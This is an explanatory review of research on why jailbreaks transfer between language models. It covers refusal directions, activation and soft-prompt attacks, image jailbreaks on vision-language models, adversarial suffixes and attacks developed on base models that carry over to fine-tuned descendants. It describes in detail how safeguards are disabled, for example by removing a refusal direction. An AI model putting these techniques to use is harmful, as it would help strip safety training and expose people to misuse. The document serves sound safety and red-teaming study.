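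Angell tentatively suggested that persona jailbreaks work because developers train models to be both helpful and harmless, and the jailbreaks set these goals against each other and push the model toward helpfulness. If so, models might share this weakness more because their developers have the same goals than because their representations have similar geometry. Two models with quite different representations could still face the same conflict.

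It is also unclear whether different kinds of jailbreaks exploit the same weakness. Angell suspects that they exploit several, which may be why nobody has found a single cause. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) gives some evidence for a common mechanism. The paper extracted a direction from the changes one class of jailbreaks made to a model's activations, then used it to make other, very different classes less effective. It also found that successful jailbreaks noticeably reduced the model's internal signal that a prompt was harmful. If many kinds of jailbreaks work this way, transfer would depend less on how similar two models are overall than on whether they have the same vulnerable signal.

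### Beyond the original 20 models

The study included no frontier models, the most capable systems of their time. Its largest models had 70 billion parameters. All 20 models were text-only, shared the same basic design and came out in 2024. Frontier developers have since changed how they train models to handle dangerous requests, for example by rewarding safe partial answers instead of outright refusals, so transfer rates could be very different today. The relationship was stronger above 14 billion parameters, but that finding is based on only six models, so it is a weak reason to expect the relationship to hold for larger ones.

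Later work has tested related ideas without repeating the whole experiment. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that a base model's representations can predict which jailbreaks will work on a fine-tuned version of it, even if the predictor's training used no data from that version. This supports a link between representations and transfer, but only among models derived from the same base model.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) is a better test of how much relatedness matters. It compares pairs from 150 models trained on 25 data mixtures, using the 10% of prompts to which one model in each pair was most vulnerable. Averaged over 24 of the mixtures, the transfer ratio was 0.994 for the most closely matched pairs (called "MZ twins" after identical human twins), 0.931 for other pairs trained on the same mixture, and 0.918 for pairs trained on different mixtures.

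More closely related models therefore shared more vulnerabilities, as the crop comparison would suggest. But changing the data mixture lowered the average ratio by only 0.013, about a fifth of the 0.063 gap between the "twins" and other models trained on the same mixture. For at least one mixture, pairs that crossed mixtures averaged 0.950, higher than the same-mixture average for any mixture (at most 0.944).

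## Why attacks on text transfer and attacks on internal activations mostly do not

Every jailbreak in the 20-model study was a piece of text, which anyone can give to any model. Someone with a copy of a model's parameters can also attack it by changing its activations directly. In most experiments, these internal attacks hardly transfer to other models, although we might expect them to transfer at least as well as text if jailbreaks exploit representations that models share.

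Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, attribute this difference to where the attacker intervenes. A data-space attack changes the input that all models read, such as text, while a representation-space attack changes the activations inside one model. They argue that data-space attacks can transfer, but representation-space attacks don't unless the two models use nearly the same internal coordinates.

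### Two networks that compute the same function

Their argument starts with a very simple network. It turns an input *x* into a representation φ(*x*), which is a list of *H* numbers, and combines those numbers into one score using a list of weights *w*, called the readout:

*f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*)

We can think of the score as how strongly the network leans toward answering a request. Now take an invertible matrix *Q*, meaning one that another matrix, *Q*⁻¹, can undo. Build a second network with the representation *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and the readout *Q*ᵀ*w*. Its score is

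(*Q*ᵀ*w*) · (*Q*⁻¹φ(*x*)) = *w*ᵀ*QQ*⁻¹φ(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*)

This is the first network's score. The two networks agree on every input, including those an attacker has altered, so any data-space attack harms both equally.

Suppose the attacker instead adds a vector δ to the representation. The first network's score changes by *w*ᵀδ and the second network's by *w*ᵀ*Q*δ. These could be equal for one particular δ by luck. For them to be equal whatever δ the attacker chooses, we need

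*w*ᵀ*Q* = *w*ᵀ

In other words, *Q* would have to leave the readout unchanged, and an arbitrary *Q* won't.

For example, if model A represents a prompt as (3, 1) and has the readout (0, 1), its score is 1. Model B is the same network rotated by a quarter turn, so its representation is (−1, 3), its readout is (−1, 0), and its score is also 1. Adding (0, 2) to both representations gives (3, 3) for A and (−1, 5) for B, which raises A's score to 3 but leaves B's at 1.

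A quarter turn in two dimensions is an extreme case, so Gupta and colleagues also worked out what happens with a random rotation in *H* dimensions. The strongest attack of a given size on the first network pushes along *w*. The share of its effect that carries over to the second network is

*R* = (*w* · *Qw*) / ‖*w*‖² = the cosine of the angle between *w* and *Qw*

After a random rotation, *Qw* is equally likely to point in any direction, and in a space with many dimensions nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to *w*. Half the time the attack even pushes the second network slightly the wrong way, so the average of *R* is zero. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about

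√(2/(π*H*))

With *H* at 4,096, a common size for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this average is 1.2%. By Gupta and colleagues' formula, halving the average takes four times as many dimensions, so it falls much more slowly than the exponential decline in harm they describe. The chance of a large effect does fall exponentially. At 4,096 dimensions, the chance that at least a tenth of the effect carries over, in either direction, is less than three in a billion.

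An attacker who knew *Q* could correct for the mismatch by adding *Q*⁻¹δ to the second network's activations, which changes its score by exactly *w*ᵀδ. Murphy and Brostow similarly fitted a rotation between models and used it to transfer directions for words. Internal attacks therefore fail in this example because the networks use different coordinates, which is the only difference between them.

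The half of the argument about data-space attacks is true almost by definition, since networks that agree on all inputs must agree on attacks. But real models may not come close enough to computing the same function for it to apply. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation. The invertible matrix does have some theoretical basis, though. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) set out a theorem for a broad class of models that includes language models. If two of these models give identical probabilities for every next token after every text, and their representations use all their dimensions, then their final representations must differ only by an invertible linear map.

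### Image classifiers and soft prompts

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on ten image classifiers with the same design and training data, each about 95% accurate. The classifiers differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The researchers looked for a single small change to 20 images of one class that would make a classifier assign them to a specific other class.

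Pixel attacks worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the source, or slightly less well. Activation attacks were as effective as pixel attacks on the source but much less effective on the others. Activation attacks at the first layer transferred best, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much there. Making the attack stronger did not improve transfer, and neither did developing it on as many as seven classifiers at once.

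The researchers attacked language models with soft prompts. A language model turns each token into a vector before its first layer, and a soft prompt is a series of extra vectors that an attacker inserts before the request's vectors. These vectors need not correspond to any words, so nobody can type a soft prompt into a chatbot. A soft prompt can be inserted only into models whose vectors have the same length. The eight models formed one group of two and two groups of three with matching vector lengths, which allowed 14 combinations of source and target.

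The researchers attacked each model five times, and another language model scored how helpful and harmful the answers were. Soft prompts that worked on the source almost never made the target's answers more harmful. However, the attack's strength on the source varied a great deal from one run to the next, which Gupta and colleagues say limits what they can conclude. They also took their text comparison from earlier work, in which a text attack developed on an open model had some success against GPT-4 and other commercial models. A text attack on the same eight models would have been a fairer comparison.

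Their best evidence that coordinates matter comes from models that share them. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved four versions from each, giving them 13 models including the original. Soft prompts consistently transferred among these models, and many worked as well on the target as on the source. To compare coordinates, they computed the cosine of the angle between two models' representations of the same text, which is 1 when the representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The cosine averaged more than 0.9 for any two of the 13 models and less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

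### Image jailbreaks

The theory grew out of the unexpected failure of image jailbreaks to transfer between vision-language models, which read images and text and answer in text. Researchers had expected transfer because altered images could fool several image classifiers and some text jailbreaks worked on several language models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested this on more than 40 models. An image developed on one model always defeated that model, whatever harmful request came with it, but had little or no effect on any other. Images that defeated eight models at once also had little or no effect on other models. Transfer was no better when the source and target shared a vision component or a language model.

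The researchers then tried targets that were almost copies of the source. Another language model scored the answers for being both harmful and helpful:

| Target | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The source itself | Not given | About 87.5% |
| Same starting point, with extra training data | About 15% | 40 to 60% |
| The source after three times as much training | About 30% | About 40% |
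| Same starting point, trained in two stages instead of one | Not given | No transfer |

Images developed on eight near-copies at once transferred almost perfectly to a ninth, unless the ninth was the model trained in two stages.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 can take about 10¹⁰⁴ forms, while an image of the size they used can take about 10 to the power of 1.9 million. With so many options, a search can find an image that exploits only quirks of the models being attacked. This would also explain why defeating eight models took no longer than defeating one.

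Gupta and colleagues offer a different explanation. The vision-language models in these experiments use a connector to convert the vision component's output into vectors the language model can use. Each model learns its own connector, so the same image becomes different vectors in different models. An image attack then behaves like a soft prompt. The two-stage result supports this explanation, because that training method adjusts only the connector before it adjusts the language model.

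They also tested this in two experiments. In the first, they took 16 vision-language models from the same collection, developed text attacks on two at a time, and tried them on the other 14 without any images. A single attack could succeed on 0 to 100% of requests, depending on the target. Transfer seemed stronger when the source and target contained the same language model, while sharing a vision component made little or no difference. Text attacks can therefore transfer between models of a kind that resisted image attacks, but they often fail. In the second experiment, the researchers bypassed the connector and developed attacks directly on the vectors that enter the language model. These attacks transferred, which suggests that the connector was the obstacle.

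*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the paper, contrasts the connectors with the shared tokenizer through which text enters. Many models from different makers have different tokenizers, so text has a common route into all models only in the sense that they have all learned to process the same words.

A problem with calling images representation-space attacks is that every vision-language model receives the same pixels, just as every image classifier does, and Gupta and colleagues count changes to a classifier's pixels as data-space attacks. By their proof, image jailbreaks would have transferred perfectly if the vision-language models had computed the same function of the pixels, so their failure to transfer shows that these models respond differently to such images. We can't tell from the kind of input alone whether an attack will transfer, because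 that depends on whether the models respond to it in the same way.

A later result makes this difficulty harder to ignore. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, developed a single image on one model from Alibaba's Qwen family and tried it on five other open models. They also tried the attack on three small commercial models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These are average attack success rates, not counting the source:

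| Requests | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBench, open models | 41% | 71% |
| AdvBench, open models | 6% | 52% |
| MM-SafetyBench, open models | 35% | 59% |
| Mixed set, commercial models | 20% | 32% |

The attack also changed the wording of the request, so the image does not account for all of the attack's success. With the new wording but no image, the average success rate on SafeBench for four of the open models was 41%, the same as with no attack. Adding the image raised it to 72%. On AdvBench, the new wording alone succeeded roughly a quarter of the time, almost entirely because of one weakly defended model, and adding the image raised this to 58%. So the image did transfer, including to models from other companies.

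The image contains shapes that look like letters. Cui and colleagues argue that vision-language models have all learned to read text and recognize patterns in pictures, so such shapes affect many of them in the same way. If they are right, this image transfers for much the same reason text does. The result also fits the explanation based on too much freedom, because Cui and colleagues restricted the images they searched. They used different models from those in the earlier failure, which could explain part of the difference. Either way, mismatched connectors are not the dependable "natural defense" that *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* suggests they might be.

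### Similar geometry in different coordinates

These results are consistent with Angell and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks transfer better between models with similar representations. They tested text attacks, and their similarity score compares which prompts are neighbors in each model, which a rotation doesn't change. If *Q* is a rotation, the two networks in the proof have a similarity score of 1 and text attacks transfer perfectly between them, but internal attacks keep about 1% of their effect.

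Some real models are roughly like this. Gupta and colleagues compared independently developed language models using centered kernel alignment, a similarity measure that ignores rotation. Scores ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99, even though the directions of the models' representations were nearly perpendicular. The highest scores may be inflated. The researchers used only 100 texts, and Gröger and colleagues found that measures of this kind can show similarity by chance when there are few inputs. The formula in the paper also leaves out the centering step, and this omission raises the score if all of a model's representations point in roughly the same direction.

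The proof may also help explain why Angell and colleagues found strong transfer between some dissimilar models. *Q* can stretch some dimensions and shrink others, as well as rotate them. This stretching and shrinking changes which prompts are neighbors and lowers the similarity score, even though the two networks still give the same output for every input. Language models have less freedom to differ in this way because they rescale their activations, but a low score still doesn't prove that two models behave differently.

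The comparison with crops is weaker for internal attacks. T-toxin worked on unrelated corn hybrids because they all had the same protein, URF13. Two language models can share a feature but represent it along different directions in their activations, so a soft prompt made for one usually won't work on the other. To reach the feature in both, an attack has to use text or another input that the models process in a similar way.

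### Shared behavior or shared features

In the proof, text attacks transfer because the networks behave identically, regardless of their representations. Jailbreaks might likewise transfer because models behave alike, or they might transfer because models share features. Shared behavior is a circular explanation if it includes how models respond to jailbreaks, because models that behave alike would then fall to the same jailbreaks by definition. It explains transfer only if similar behavior on other inputs, such as harmless requests, predicts which jailbreaks will transfer.

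An early experiment with image classifiers suggests that attacks transfer because networks behave alike rather than because they share internal features. *Graph-Based Similarity of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes four networks with the same design but different random starting values. Ordinary images produced fairly similar representations in all four. Images altered to fool one network also fooled the other three, but produced different representations in each, and the paper concludes that the attacks did not transfer by activating the same features. However, any wrong answer counted as a success, so the networks may have failed in different ways instead of sharing one weakness.

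The broadest evidence on language models comes from *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026). They mapped 82 models from 24 providers using only the models' answers, placing models with similar answers close together. A model's position helped predict how often jailbreaks would succeed on it, and answers to harmless questions were about as useful as answers to a typical category of harmful ones. This avoids the circularity, but it predicts a model's overall vulnerability, and two models can be equally vulnerable overall while being vulnerable to different jailbreaks.

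Helm and colleagues also tested whether defenses transfer. Each defense was a sample refusal placed before the request, and they applied the one that worked best on one model to others. It worked better on models whose answers were more similar to the first model's. Borrowing a defense from the nearest model on the map cut the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for one from a model by the same provider. But those figures come from keyword matching. When a language model judged the answers, the reductions were nearly equal, at 22.1 and 21.2 points. The defenses also made models refuse far more harmless requests, so they may have worked by making models refuse more in general rather than by protecting against a shared weakness.

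Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have nearly identical outputs but very different representations, although exactly identical outputs guarantee closely related ones. They construct pairs of models that group inputs in the same way but arrange the groups differently. As the vectors that score the possible answers get longer, both models become almost certain of the same answers, so the difference between their outputs shrinks toward zero while their representations remain as different as before. They also found a similar mismatch among real image classifiers that performed about equally well. In other experiments, on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, so large models that behave alike may be more likely to have similar representations too.

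Similar behavior on ordinary text may not extend to jailbreaks either. Nielsen and colleagues average the difference in outputs over typical inputs, so a rare kind of input barely affects the average. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, notes that two models may agree only because the test inputs are easy, and that unusual inputs tend to reveal their differences. It concludes that measures of behavior and measures of representations can't generally be expected to correlate.

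*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compares models on unusual inputs by measuring how often they answer each jailbreak prompt without refusing. These rates had a correlation of 0.811 between two models with the same pretraining data and safety training but separate pretraining runs, and 0.984 between two models built on the same pretraining run. Models with the same training therefore behave alike on many jailbreaks, but they are some way from computing the same function, which the proof assumes they do.

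Shared behavior therefore seems to be the more direct cause of transfer for text attacks, and similar representations matter mainly because models that have them tend to behave alike. Internal attacks also require the models' coordinates to match. The distillation experiments can't separate these two explanations for text transfer, because distillation changes behavior and representations at once. A better test would measure both kinds of similarity on harmless prompts for the same pairs of models. If similar representations still predicted which jailbreaks transfer among pairs whose answers were equally similar, shared features would explain some transfer that shared behavior does not. The 20 models that Angell and colleagues studied would be a good place to start.

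## Whether refusal is the shared weak point

One gene determined which corn plants caught the blight in 1970, so overall resemblance between plants was a poor guide to which were vulnerable. The equivalent in language models would be a feature that many models share and that determines whether jailbreaks work on them. The leading candidate is the mechanism by which models refuse requests, which is meant to protect, as was the oat gene behind Victoria blight.

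### A refusal direction in each of 13 models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and compared its average activations:

*r* = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions)

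This gives a candidate direction at every layer. For each model, the researchers kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on other instructions and called it the refusal direction. Without it, the models answered many harmful requests they had previously refused. When it was added to the activations, the models refused harmless requests, including one about the health benefits of yoga.

Any two sets of instructions will produce somewhat different average activations, so it is not surprising that *r* exists. It was surprising how strongly this one direction affected refusal, though the effect varied. When both models had their makers' default instructions, removing *r* gave a success rate of 79.2% on Qwen 7B and 22.6% on Llama 2 7B for a standard set of harmful requests. Without those instructions, the rates were 74.8% for Qwen and 79.9% for Llama.

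Arditi and colleagues found a direction separately for each of the 13 models, in that model's own coordinates, so success in all 13 does not show that the models share a mechanism. They also caution that the direction might represent something other than refusal, such as harm or danger.

### More than one way to refuse

Later work found that refusal is more complicated. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions that control refusal instead of computing them from averages. In models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, they found sets of perpendicular directions *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ for which every combination

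λ₁*b*₁ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ, with no λ below zero

also controls refusal. These combinations form a cone. Perpendicular directions can still affect one another in later layers, so the researchers also looked for directions that remain separate when someone intervenes on one of them. They found several, which suggests that a model can have more than one mechanism for refusing.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, of questions with missing information and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions in the model's activations for any two kinds typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction. Yet adding any of these directions raised the refusal rate in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected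 how the model phrased its refusal. Removing the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated those refusals, but the model still refused about 30 to 50% of the requests that had nothing to do with safety.

For harmful requests alone, a single direction approximates refusal fairly well. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that the best single direction captured 73.5 to 79.7% of the set of harmful-refusal directions in each of three models.

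Recognizing harm may also be separate from refusing. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, and showed that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. This matters for the comparison with crops because models could learn to recognize harm from ordinary text, long before safety training teaches them to refuse.

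### What makes a suffix transfer

Some automated attacks add a meaningless suffix to a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues found that one such suffix, tested on one small model, lowered the activation along the refusal direction to about the level for harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with 10,000 suffixes for each of two small models, Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 1B, and 100 for each of two larger ones, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B.

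The researchers measured three properties. Suppose a model's activations have only two dimensions and its refusal direction is (1, 0). A harmful request has the representation (5, 2), and adding a suffix changes it to (1, 5).

- The request's *refusal connectivity* is 5, its activation along the refusal direction before the suffix.
- The *suffix push* is 4, the amount by which the suffix lowers that activation.
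- The *orthogonal shift* is 3, the size of the change at right angles to the refusal direction.

The researchers then checked how well each property predicted whether a suffix would work on a request. The table converts their results into odds ratios, so a value of 2 means the odds of success doubled when the property increased by one standard deviation.

| Property | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
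|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.23 | 0.76 |
| Suffix push | 3.35 | 2.53 | 4.62 | 0.95 |
| Orthogonal shift | 2.64 | 2.27 | 7.39 | 1.34 |

Suffixes that pushed activations further from refusal usually worked better. Vicuna was an exception when the researchers analyzed this push alone, but not when they analyzed all three properties together. Shifts orthogonal to the refusal direction mattered on every model, so the refusal direction is only part of the explanation.

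A suffix developed for one request was only slightly more likely to work on another if the two requests were similar in meaning. The effect was largest on Vicuna, where one standard deviation more similarity raised the odds by 53%. On Llama 2, the effect was positive or negative depending on how the researchers measured meaning. If suffixes exploited gaps in safety training on particular topics, we would expect similarity to matter more. The weak effect suggests that suffixes act on something common to many harmful requests.

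Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests within one model. Ball and colleagues analyzed transfer between models only for Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. For suffixes developed on Llama, the same three properties predicted success on Qwen. Too few suffixes developed on Qwen worked on Llama for the analysis to detect any effect. Llama was the harder model to jailbreak, so suffixes that worked on it may have been stronger.

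The explanation also leaves open why a suffix developed on Llama should push Qwen's activations away from refusal. A model that no longer represents a request as something to refuse will probably answer it, so saying that a suffix pushes activations away from refusal is very close to saying that the jailbreak works.

Ball and colleagues also tried to change the properties directly. Rewording requests to activate the refusal direction less made suffixes work slightly more often, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. They then altered the automated search to favor a larger push or a larger orthogonal shift. On Llama 3.2, the best settings raised the success rate from 1.38% to 2.14% for push and from 1.45% to 2.65% for the orthogonal shift. Favoring either property too strongly lowered the success rate below its original level. These gains support a causal role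 for both properties. However, the researchers picked the best of six settings after seeing the results, and they did not test transfer to another model.

### Different jailbreaks, similar shifts

Suffixes are only one kind of jailbreak. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* used 26 types and 352 harmful requests, and found that a direction extracted from one class of jailbreaks could weaken others. For each type that worked on a model, the researchers averaged the change it made to the model's activations and called the result a jailbreak vector.

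In four models that were fairly easy to jailbreak, the average cosine similarity between these vectors was 0.49 to 0.66. Vectors for an unrelated emotion and for an unsuccessful jailbreak were much less similar to them. The researchers subtracted each vector from a model's activations while it responded to jailbreaks that had previously succeeded. The average success rate fell from 100% to between 0.1% and 4.5%, depending on the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same size lowered it only to between 57% and 71%.

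After the intervention, jailbreaks succeeded least often on Qwen 1.5 14B, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by 16 percentage points. The vectors also protected three better-defended Llama models, but only two or three types of jailbreak worked on those models often enough to study.

A reduced internal signal of harmfulness seems to explain much of the similarity in effect. When the researchers took the harmfulness direction out of the jailbreak vectors before subtracting them, the vectors protected Vicuna 13B much less, and the success rate rose from 2% to 48%. Two findings do not fit this explanation:

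- MPT 7B was an exception. Jailbreaks lowered its harmfulness signal much less, and taking out the harmfulness direction raised the success rate only from 4.5% to 6.6%.
- The size of the reduction did not track success. Asking for a poem lowered the signal more than most other jailbreaks but worked only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. One persona jailbreak worked about 96% of the time on Qwen with a fairly small reduction.

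*JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in five models under seven kinds of attack. The attacks weakened the parts of each model that favored refusal and strengthened those that favored agreement. But the paper also cites work by Kirch and colleagues in which different attacks had distinct features, so the attacks probably don't rely only on a common mechanism.

All these comparisons are between types of jailbreak on the same model. They suggest that many jailbreaks exploit the same weak point in that model, but not that other models share it. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* also left out jailbreaks that encode the request, the type that Angell and colleagues found least likely to transfer.

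### Convergence and inheritance

Corn plants had the same weakness because they inherited copies of one gene. Models can also inherit features, if developers build them from the same base model. But models trained separately could develop the same weakness without copying anything, either because their makers use similar safety training or because the models learn about harm from similar text. The possible causes predict different patterns of transfer:

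| Pair of models | Inherited from a base model | Produced by similar safety training | Learned separately from similar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model, different safety training | Strong transfer | Weak transfer | Strong transfer |
| Different base models, same safety training | Weak transfer | Strong transfer | Strong transfer |

The 1970 corn crop was most like the bottom row, because companies had put one cytoplasm into many unrelated lines. Developers could do something similar by training many base models on the same safety data.

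The best evidence for convergence comes from models with very different designs. Most language models use attention, which lets them look back at earlier tokens directly. State-space models such as Falcon-Mamba instead carry information forward in a running summary. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, fitted a rotation between the activations of a Llama model and those of three models with other designs. They used it to carry Llama's refusal direction into each of these models and then removed that direction there. These are the shares of harmful requests that the models answered:

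| Model and location | Before | Llama's direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Zamba2, state-space layers | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |

Removing Llama's direction from Falcon-Mamba had about as much effect as removing Falcon-Mamba's own, which raised the share to 41.5%. The result for RWKV-6 is weaker, because removing a random direction also did a lot of damage.

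A rotation can map any direction onto any other of the same length, which weakens Bosco and Srinivasan's argument that a rotation cannot create a refusal direction that isn't already there. Because they fitted theirs on harmful and harmless prompts, the fitting itself would produce some agreement between the two models' refusal directions. There is better evidence in the fact that a harm detector transferred from Llama did as well on new categories of harm as Falcon-Mamba's own detector, and both did worse on the same categories. The evidence would be stronger still if a rotation fitted only on ordinary text, as Murphy and Brostow's was on common words, also mapped one model's refusal direction onto the other's.

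Even a perfect match would leave the cause open, because the experiment varied the models' designs without controlling what they had learned from.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tests inheritance more directly by comparing the Llama 3.1 8B base model with two chat models built from it, Meta's own Instruct version and one trained on sample answers from a different post-training dataset. Instruct normally refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction reduced this to 1%, removing the other chat model's reduced it to 36%, and removing the base model's reduced it only to 95%. By contrast, the base model's direction for telling true statements from false ones worked about as well in the chat models as their own did.

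So Instruct did not simply inherit its refusal direction from the base model. Its direction was partly interchangeable, without any rotation, with that of a sibling with different post-training. The siblings likely inherited the same coordinates and then learned to refuse in similar ways. However, adding the base model's direction made the other chat model refuse 85% of harmless requests, which is some evidence for inheritance. The study also counted refusals by keyword.

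Nguyen and colleagues tested three base models with three kinds of safety training, which comes closest to covering both rows of the table of predictions. One method used sample answers, another added written reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful, and the third used pairs of better and worse answers. For each base model, the refusal directions from sample answers and from paired answers were more similar to each other than to the direction from reasoning. Vulnerability also varied by base model. After training on sample answers, Llama and Gemma were especially vulnerable to jailbreaks in ordinary language, such as personas, while Qwen resisted those better but remained vulnerable to encoded requests.

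This suggests that both ancestry and safety training affect which jailbreaks work. But the researchers did not measure whether jailbreaks that worked on one of their nine models also worked on the others. They also used a different set of examples for the paired answers, so the method was not the only thing that changed. Trying the same jailbreaks on all nine models would be an inexpensive test of the predictions.

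### Whether safety training creates the weakness

Breeders protected corn by removing *T-urf13*, whereas removing the refusal direction makes a model easier to misuse. By this test, refusal is a defense that jailbreaks disable rather than a susceptibility gene.

Base models show the same thing, since they often answer harmful requests before anyone has taught them to refuse. Nguyen and colleagues measured how often each model gave harmful answers to 420 prompts, which included plain harmful requests and six types of jailbreak:

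| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.5% | 72.1% | 33.3% |
| Sample answers | 34.3% | 31.0% | 7.4% |
| Sample answers with reasoning | 6.7% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Paired answers | 1.2% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Safety training lowered the rate every time. But on a separate set of 2,000 jailbreak prompts, training on sample answers lowered Llama's rate only from 55.5% to 47.8%. We would expect this if safety training leaves gaps, like the missing defense in corn susceptible to *Cochliobolus carbonum*.

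If refusal training created a weakness like the one behind Victoria blight, some jailbreaks would work on safety-trained models but fail on the base models from which they were trained. The nearest known case is the distillation experiment in which training on o1-mini's refusals backfired, but it does not show that jailbreaks exploited the refusal mechanism itself.

If models do have a susceptibility gene, their readiness to follow instructions, including strange ones, may be a better candidate than refusal. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* raises the possibility that a model can recognize a request as harmful and still comply because following instructions takes priority. A model that ignored unusual instructions would resist many jailbreaks, but it would also be much less useful. Like the conflict between goals that Angell described, this readiness could be a weakness shared by models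 that refuse in different ways.

One experiment could help separate these possibilities. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes a defense that randomly removes the refusal direction during fine-tuning, so the model has to learn to refuse without relying on it. Researchers could train a target model this way, then compare the success rates of jailbreaks that had worked on an ordinary source model and jailbreaks that had failed on that source. If the refusal direction was the shared weak point, the first group should lose most of its advantage over the second. If the advantage remained, the models would have to share some other weakness.

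## Models built from one base model and models trained apart

Language models, like crop varieties, can be closely or distantly related. The closest are copies with the same parameters, followed by models fine-tuned differently from one base model, models that learned from another model's answers, and models that different developers trained separately. If jailbreaks exploit inherited features, transfer should fall at each of these steps. It does tend to fall, but how far depends heavily on the kind of attack. Among leading commercial models, an attack's strength seems to matter more than how closely the models are related.

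### Copies of one model

Two copies of a model compute the same function, so text that can defeat one can defeat the other. Measured transfer still falls short of 100%, because a model generates text partly at random, so an attack that worked once may fail the next time. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran 2,679 successful attacks from a public competition, including on the models those attacks had first defeated. Many failed the second time, though at least half succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models.

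The competition's rules probably account for some of these failures. Competitors could try an attack repeatedly and ask for a verdict only after seeing a promising response. An attack that works one time in five could therefore be recorded as a success, but a single rerun would fail four times in five. Transfer rates between different models should be compared with the rate at which attacks work again on their source. If only 50% work again on their source, a transfer rate of 40% to another model is 80% of the rate expected for an exact copy.

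Companies also run compressed copies, which store each parameter less precisely. Compression makes little difference to transfer. In a later version of *One Leak Away*, attacks on eight fine-tuned models had an average success rate of 75.1% at 16 bits per parameter, 76.3% at 8 bits and 73.5% at 4 bits.

### Descendants of one base model

*One Leak Away* also provides the most direct evidence on inheritance. Tan, Yu and Sakuma fine-tuned several open models separately on each of five public datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of mathematics problems. They then developed attacks on each base model and tried them on its five fine-tuned versions, using 100 harmful requests.

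The table gives average success rates on the descendants of four base models. The standard attack searches for a string of text to add to a request. The guided attack also uses the base model's activations.

| Base model | Standard attack made on the descendant itself | Standard attack made on the base | Guided attack made on the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.8% | 12.4% | 51.2% |
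| DeepSeek 7B | 50.4% | 22.8% | 86.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 36.0% | 12.6% | 65.4% |

The standard attack was a third to a half as successful when researchers developed it on the base model instead of the descendant. The guided attack did better than the standard attack, even though it never used the target's parameters. An attacker who can download a base model may therefore be able to jailbreak a private product built from it.

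The rates for attacks made on the base model are lower bounds on the transfer rate defined earlier, because the researchers divided the number of prompts that defeated both the base and the descendant by all 100 requests.

The descendants were also very similar to their base models, as each had been trained on just one pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples of ordinary tasks. Almost all of them still refused plain harmful requests nearly every time. Adding up to 2,000 safety examples to one Llama 2 descendant's training data lowered the guided attack's success rate from nearly 60%, but never below 42%.

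Inheritance does not seem limited to small models. In the later version, the guided attack succeeded on 56 to 64% of requests for descendants of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and on 52 to 58% for descendants of a Llama 3 model of the same size. However, the researchers fine-tuned both models by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of additional ones, which may have kept the descendants unusually similar to their bases.

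### Reading transfer from the base model's activations

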